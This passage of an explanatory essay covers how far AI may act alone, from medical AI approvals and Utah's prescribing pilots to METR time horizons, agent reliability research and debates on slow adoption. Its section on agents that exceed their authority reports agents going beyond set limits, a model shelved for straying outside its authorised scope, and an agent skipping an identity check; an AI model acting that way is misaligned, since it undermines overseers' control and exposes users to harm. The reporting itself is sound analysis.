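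Gommers and colleagues published that count in The Lancet in January 2026, reporting 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The 12% difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without raising the share of healthy women called back.

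That is strong evidence for this way of using AI, at least in Sweden and with the trial's one AI system and one make of mammography machine. The trial doesn't show that AI can safely read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Vara's system, which reports clearly normal mammograms by itself, goes further than anything MASAI tested.

### Eye screening without a specialist

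The FDA had allowed autonomous diagnosis years earlier, for a narrower task. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect this damage in adults with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs.

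Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild damage and 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

The system misses about one case in eight. This is more tolerable than it sounds because the damage usually develops slowly, so the next year's test can often catch a missed case, and because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The system can also be tested against expert grading of high-quality retinal images. Its maker accepts liability for its errors and carries malpractice insurance, so a clinic doesn't have to answer for a diagnosis that none of its staff made.

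The system still spread slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large American database of insurance claims and found 15,097 claims for AI eye screening up to mid-2023. Insurers had a dedicated billing code for only the last two and a half years of that period, and the database didn't cover everyone. But about 38 million Americans have diabetes, so even several times 15,097 claims would be tiny by comparison.

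### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than other American states in letting AI treat patients. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements for selected companies, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The first company, Doctronic, started renewing prescriptions for 190 common drugs in December 2025, charging $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Its AI asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, and recommends a renewal if it finds no problem. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

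A physician has to approve every prescription renewal during the first phase, although early reports described the AI as prescribing without a doctor. This requirement was still in place in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 31% of its referrals overcautious.

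Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would hold back about 65 of those. Those 65 patients wouldn't necessarily come to harm if the AI acted alone, because two physicians might also disagree about when a test is needed. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, although outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system.

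In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to a pharmacist. To reach this phase, Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of drugs and the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Even the stricter threshold can't show that serious errors are rare enough. Zero serious errors in 250 renewals would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. An AI that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance (0.999^250) of completing 250 without one. Utah therefore also relies on limiting which drugs the AI can renew and on monitoring after physicians scale back their review.

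In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because renewing a prescription can require a fresh clinical judgement. The state continued the pilot but later removed two drugs from it, butalbital and flecainide. Michelle Mello, a health-law researcher at Stanford, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injured a patient. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, and the state requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription. In the second phase, that physician may never have seen the case, and a court might have to decide how to divide the blame.

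Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets AI write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). To leave this stage, Nolla must show that the AI agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and never missed a reason to stop. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

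Utah has also approved pilots for psychiatric drug renewals by Legion Health, other drug renewals by August AI, and pelvic-floor exercise plans by Expect Fitness. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the medical board filed a complaint in May in a case that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) lists among recent enforcement actions over AI chatbots.

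### What each system may do alone in late 2026

Language models are now also in medical devices that the FDA regulates. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with language models that deal directly with patients. According to UpDoc, the software can detect when a diabetic patient's blood sugar is out of range, adjust the insulin dose within limits a physician has approved, and arrange a follow-up test. This is high-stakes work, because too much insulin can kill. But UpDoc's software isn't the first to adjust insulin doses, since in 2016 the FDA approved a pump that does so automatically.

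| System | What it may do without a clinician checking each case | What it may not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (IDx-DR) | Refer adults with diabetes to an eye specialist or advise another test in a year | Treat patients or screen for other eye diseases |
| ChestLink, in Europe | Report chest X-rays without abnormalities | Report any other X-ray |
| Vara, in Europe | Report clearly normal mammograms | Report any other mammogram |
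| UpDoc, by its own account | Adjust insulin within limits a physician has approved | Go beyond those limits |
| Doctronic, in Utah (October) | Nothing in the first phase; later, renew listed drugs | Start treatments, change doses or renew controlled drugs |
| August AI, in Utah | Nothing in the first phase; later, renew listed drugs for stable adults | Start treatments or change doses |
| Nolla Health, in Utah | Nothing for the first 100 patients; then prescribe eight acne creams and gels | Prescribe pills, or treat children or severe acne |

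None of these systems is allowed to decide what to do for an undiagnosed patient. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

### Weak systems or slow rules

Poor performance doesn't seem to be the only reason medicine has adopted AI slowly. For two systems, incentives seem to explain adoption better than accuracy does. Epic's sepsis model performed poorly but reached hundreds of hospitals, because it came with software they already used and only advised their staff. IDx-DR passed its trial and won authorisation, but few clinics used it. A clinic had to buy a camera, change its routine and find a way to get paid, while much of the benefit went to patients and insurers years later.

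Slow rules alone don't explain the record either. Utah waived its own prescribing laws, but ten months later physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal. In Europe, ChestLink and Vara are certified for autonomous use, which contradicts the radiologist Ángel Morales's claim in Xataka that European law bars AI from making autonomous clinical decisions. Regulators in both places have been willing to allow autonomy once someone defines the task tightly enough and supplies evidence, but nobody has done that yet for most of a radiologist's or family doctor's work.

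Gathering the evidence takes years even when the system works. The MASAI trial took nearly five years to get from its first participant to its results on interval cancers, because researchers had to wait for those cancers to appear. Faster software can't shorten that wait, and a company may have replaced its system by the time the results arrive.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It raised the idea in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, along with the idea of evaluating products in a way similar to how physicians qualify (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper doesn't set policy. If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before sale, useful systems would reach patients earlier, but more patients would also encounter errors that a longer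 trial might have caught. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want AI developers to be responsible for their products' safety, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Making developers responsible could remove one of the main reasons for doctors to repeat the AI's work.

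Even if the rules changed quickly, AI companies might not earn much at first. At $4 each, Doctronic would need 250 million renewals to earn $1 billion, and Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app. Regulators have started with tasks that take a clinician little time, so each one is worth little. AI companies could earn far more by taking over a large part of a job that pays $571,000 a year, but that would require evidence on many more tasks, each of which might need its own trial.

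## Software agents and the arithmetic of reliability

A software agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files and search the web. It reads the results and continues until it treats the task as finished. Companies can try agents more freely than hospitals can try medical AI, because people can undo most software work and no regulator has to approve it in advance.

Agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person days, but the best-known figures are based on a 50% success rate. Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard "does not address reliable performance". If an agent succeeds at a two-day task only half the time, someone still has to check all of its work. An unnoticed failure in a payment system could also cost more than many successes save.

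### Time horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The testing organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do rather than how long it works, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

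The first four rows below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR has changed its tasks and corrected its calculations over the years, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
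| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Growth is also now faster than the seven-month doubling in METR's original paper. Poleg's chart of METR's later results shows a doubling time of about 188 days over all years, but 129 days (a little over four months) since 2023.

The longest time horizon estimates are very uncertain. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR therefore marks every measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

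On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new study with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The last row of the table comes from press coverage of this study. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon is still doubling, about every 3.6 months.

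Agents did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's original tasks also differ from high-stakes work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself lists several features that make the tasks unrealistic, including that a computer can score all of them automatically and that very few punish a single mistake. An agent that breaks something halfway through a task can usually repair it and still pass, but an agent that sends a large payment to the wrong account may not be able to get the money back.

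### From half the time to nearly always

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from a 50% horizon to a stricter standard. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. A long task is then a series of short ones, and the agent has to complete them all. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

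With a constant failure rate r, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = e^(−rt), so t = −ln(p) / r.

Dividing this by the same expression for p = 0.5 removes r:

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do 14-minute tasks with 99% success and 83-second tasks with 99.9% success.

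How long would it take to make such an agent reliable on tasks of eight hours, a normal working day? It would complete about 71% of them now. To complete 99%, it would need a 50% horizon of

8 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 552 hours.

That is 34.5 times 16 hours, or about 5.1 doublings. The table counts from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and shows both the recent and older doubling times.

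| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Doublings | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 552 hours | 5.1 | 20 months (early 2028) | 36 months (spring 2029) |
| 99.9% | 5,542 hours | 8.4 | 34 months (early 2029) | 59 months (spring 2031) |
| 99.9999% (one failure in a million) | 5.5 million hours | 18.4 | 74 months (mid-2032) | 129 months (early 2037) |

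METR's November figures hardly change the faster dates. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% reliability in early 2028 and 99.9% in early 2029. All these dates depend on developers' computing power continuing to grow as it has, and slower growth would delay them.

METR could not test a time horizon as long as the one in the last row, because 5.5 million hours is more than 2,700 years of full-time work. The figure makes more sense as a failure rate. On Ord's model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about once in every 23 hours of human work. Each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate, and the row shows how long the halving would have to continue.

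### Testing the model against METR's data

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's published horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

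The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. The model's 50% horizon is 16 hours or more, so the ratio is at most about 0.25.

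All these ratios are below Ord's prediction, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies. The dates in the table are therefore probably too early. How much too early depends on the curve, and METR's own curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, b is 1 and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then need 5.6 doublings to reach 99% on eight-hour tasks, instead of 5.1. With the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, b is about 0.58 and the agent would need 10.3 doublings, which would take 41 months at the faster pace and 72 at the slower one. The results for that single model were noisy, so 41 months is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

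In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. For every model, the best-fitting curve had a failure rate that fell as the task went on. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

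Even the fall in the failure rate may be only apparent. Suppose an agent has a high, constant failure rate on half the tasks and a low, constant rate on the other half. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier half, so the average failure rate seems to fall although it never changes within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can always arise this way when b is 1 or less. The curve alone therefore can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

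An agent's failures are partly predictable because they cluster on certain tasks. Zhao cites a finding that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. He also cites an analysis in which requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas it would be four times shorter with Ord's constant failure rate and independent runs. A company that can identify the tasks where an agent tends to fail could keep them for people and let the agent do the rest alone, much as Vara's system reports only clearly normal mammograms.

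METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the same arithmetic that RAND applied to driverless cars. METR's evaluations usually have about 1,000 runs in total.

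### Reliability measured directly

Researchers at Princeton University have tried to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have to limit rare disasters. They divide reliability into four dimensions and use twelve metrics to score them:

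- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words a request differently.
- Predictability is whether its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks its rules and how much harm that does.

One of the consistency metrics is

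outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 on that task. If it succeeds in three out of five, it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. An airline agent like that might give one customer a refund and refuse another with exactly the same claim.

They measure predictability with the Brier score, turned round so that higher is better:

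predictability = 1 − average over all tasks of (c − y)².

Here c is the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

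Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. Models handled broken tools fairly well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Their confidence moved closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, though, they got no better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest models got worse.

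Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because a good average can hide a rare disaster. The newest models had improved markedly on safety. When agents on τ-bench broke a rule, the most common problem was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but a bank or an airline would have to pay for each one.

The consistency formula also makes the result harder to interpret, because it gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task every time and a score near zero to a better one that solves the same task half the time. This may help explain why smaller models often scored at least as high on consistency as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

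The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. It gives good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but it can't show how reliable the newest agents are at a particular company's work.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as an example of how strict safety-critical industries are. If every failure by an agent were catastrophic, an agent that fails once in 23 hours would need to become about 43 million times more reliable to meet that target. On Ord's model that would take 25 doublings, or 8 to 15 years at the two paces in the table. Most failures by software agents do far less damage, so few jobs need anything like this standard. Aircraft builders also add backups so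 that a single failure doesn't bring down the plane, which means they don't need every part to be that reliable.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates what share of real research tasks agents completed without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

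Success varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

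These results are far below those on METR's benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a week on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's agents here fell just short of 50% on tasks of two to four hours. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, or 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than extrapolations from METR's benchmark.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure human time. METR's professionals are new to each task, and someone who knows the field might finish in a tenth of the time. That would still leave Naam's gaps at three- to fourfold. His estimates also depend on his adjustments for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Even so, companies' own records are better evidence than benchmarks of which work they can hand over to agents, because real tasks include unclear instructions and code that nobody has tidied up for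 a test.

Real work doesn't clearly show slower progress, though. OpenAI's figures imply that the horizon doubled in about seven and a half months on Ord's model, or about four months on METR's curve with b equal to 1. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so both estimates are uncertain.

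People were willing to pay a lot for agents that needed this much help. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI isn't an ordinary customer, since it supplies the agents itself, but its usage still shows that an agent can be valuable well before it can work unsupervised.

Agents also appear to have sped up AI development as a whole. METR spent nearly three months examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt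 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

If that continues, even the earlier dates in the table could be too late. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Its measure of progress also favours tasks that are easy to verify, and its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

Anthropic and Google also publicise how much of their code AI writes. A high share shows that AI is useful, but not that it is reliable, because engineers and automatic tests can reject bad code before anyone uses it. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still employ people to decide what to build and whether it works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI seldom did high-level planning, and that people set the priorities and assessed the results.

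### What checking and repeated attempts can add

Customers buy a whole system, which can be much more reliable than the model inside it because it can include tests, several attempts and human review. If a check accepted all the good work of the agent that completes 71% of eight-hour tasks, and caught 95% of its failures, only about 2% of the accepted work would be wrong, compared with 29% without the check. Getting that down to 0.1% would depend more on the quality of the check than on that of the agent, and the check would have to catch about 99.8% of failures.

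Retrying helps an AI agent less when it keeps failing at the same tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 99.9% of the time. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, three attempts would raise the share of tasks it solved from 50% to about 63%, and more attempts could raise it to at most about 67%.

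The system also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. A second copy of the same model is a weak judge if it tends to make the same mistakes, and the high agreement between repeated runs suggests it might. A different kind of check, such as running the program on known examples, is more likely to catch an error that the model misses.

Checking AI's work takes little effort when a computer can do it. A test suite can run a new program thousands of times in minutes, and proof-checking software can confirm each step of a mathematical proof. Developers can use these automatic checks to train models by rewarding answers that pass, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. So AI tends to improve fastest in fields where people can most easily catch its mistakes, and success there is weaker evidence of how well it will do where mistakes are harder to catch.

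However, tests only cover what someone thought to test. A payment program may pass every test and still lose money when two customers pay at the same moment. Companies limit this risk by releasing new software to a few users first and keeping the old version ready, which works as long as they can reverse the damage.

Checking is slow when the reviewer has to repeat the work. If an engineer can review eight hours of an agent's work in one hour, the agent saves seven. A radiologist who still reads every scan in full saves no reading time by using AI. For some work, feedback comes too late to help. A research group may need years to find out whether it chose a good direction. A large trade executes at once, so any check has to come before it.

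Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between assistants and systems that act alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its suggestions first, but it would be unacceptable in a job where its output takes effect immediately. Coding assistants could therefore spread widely before they were reliable.

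### Agents that exceed their authority

A check on the finished work can miss what an agent did along the way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller knew the booking reference. The caller really was the customer, so nothing went wrong, but the next caller might be a thief. The researchers therefore score whether an agent keeps to its rules even when breaking them does no harm.

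In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Several developers had also reported that year that, during tests or training, their agents went beyond their set limits. A more capable model can make this problem worse, since it can do more with any access it wasn't supposed to use.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, so the setback to its product line was short. The release doesn't show how often the new model exceeds its authority. But the episode shows that poor reliability can delay revenue even when customers would have been willing to check the model's work, because OpenAI could not sell a model it had decided not to release.

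## How slowly institutions adopt AI, and the dates forecasters give

Even a reliable AI system can't act alone in a hospital or a bank until the institution changes how it works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such changes to take decades, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI's effects to be very large but gradual.

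### The argument for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through firms and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to the World Bank, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and much later people may come to expect software tailored to each of them.

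Their argument has five steps:

1. AI changes the economy only when people use it, so a better model in a laboratory has no effect by itself.
2. Before people can use it well, developers have to build products, workers have to learn when to rely on them, and organisations and sometimes laws have to change.
3. Much of this takes time for reasons outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove the delay.
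4. The delay is longest where errors are costly, because developers can't let the system learn by failing freely.
5. The largest economic effects will therefore take decades, even if AI methods improve very quickly, and high-stakes uses will be among the slowest.

Electrification is their main evidence for the third step. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to learn how to do this by experiment.

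AI avoids part of that delay, because an office worker can use a chatbot without a new building. But however good the model is, an insurance company that wants AI to settle claims still has to decide who is responsible when a claim is wrongly denied and how the customer can appeal.

The comparison with electricity also weakens the case for an AI winter. Power companies could charge for electricity during the decades when it did little for productivity. AI companies can likewise earn money from customers who have gained little so far, as long as those customers expect to gain more.

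For the fourth step, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improve in a similar cycle, where better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That cycle took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand the range of driving conditions each time.

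They had also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the type of neural network behind today's language models.

One of their examples is Epic's sepsis model, which they cite to show why complex models are hard to test for high-stakes work. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the model look better in tests than it was. But hospitals adopted it widely, so it is a poor example of slow diffusion.

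Narayanan and Kapoor favor audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs that stop an AI system when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every AI decision forever, because they think that person would either start approving decisions without checking them or make the company too slow to compete. Their view therefore allows autonomous use, but only after institutions have built these controls.

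### Replies from the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that they look at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis model, but in one study he cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, usually without asking their institution. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

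Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that giving people access to AI is different from getting them to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They added that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous fields. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but their use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

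Both sides can be right about doctors, because they are mostly describing different uses. A doctor can ask a chatbot for advice without anyone's permission, but AI can prescribe by itself only if a hospital, a regulator and usually an insurer allow it. In practice, though, AI advice can also take effect without a real check. Lawyers have signed and filed documents citing cases that their AI had made up.

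Alexander also argues that it matters little if most institutions adopt AI slowly, as long as a few important ones move quickly. In *AI 2027* these are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and use their own newest models at once. If that produces far more capable AI, he expects it to help overcome other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's development supports Alexander's claim about the companies. There is much less evidence that faster progress at AI companies shortens the delay before hospitals or courts adopt AI.

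Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. AI has needed far more experience to learn to drive because it learns less from each example, and he sees no reason to assume this will last.

This reply works well for learning to drive, but less well for proving that the driver is safe. Even if an AI system learned in 20 hours, its developers would still need the hundreds of millions of test miles that RAND calculated. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because people have a century of experience with human drivers. People know much less about how a new AI system will fail.

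The delay also depends on who is using the AI. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *AI as Normal Technology* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow diffusion restrains people who are accountable for their mistakes much more than people who want to do harm.

### Insurers that exclude AI

A company that lets AI act alone will usually want insurance against a disaster. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

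Insurers worry partly about many customers having the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the companies all use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the insurer will have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average is still ten claims a year, but a bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

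The exclusions are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. And in 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London started covering losses from faulty chatbots and other AI tools.

Insurance seems easiest to arrange when one company runs a narrow system and can show its track record, as with the eye-screening system LumineticsCore or Waymo's cars. A company with a new use for AI has no track record, and may struggle to build one without insurance.

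### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act was supposed to impose most of its duties on high-risk systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July, days before the original start date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in listed fields such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

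This makes it harder to blame the AI Act for slow adoption in the meantime. A European bank that keeps people in charge of loan decisions in 2027 may be preparing for the new duties, but the Act won't yet require it to meet them. European data-protection law still restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and medical AI such as Vara's needs a CE mark whatever happens to the AI Act.

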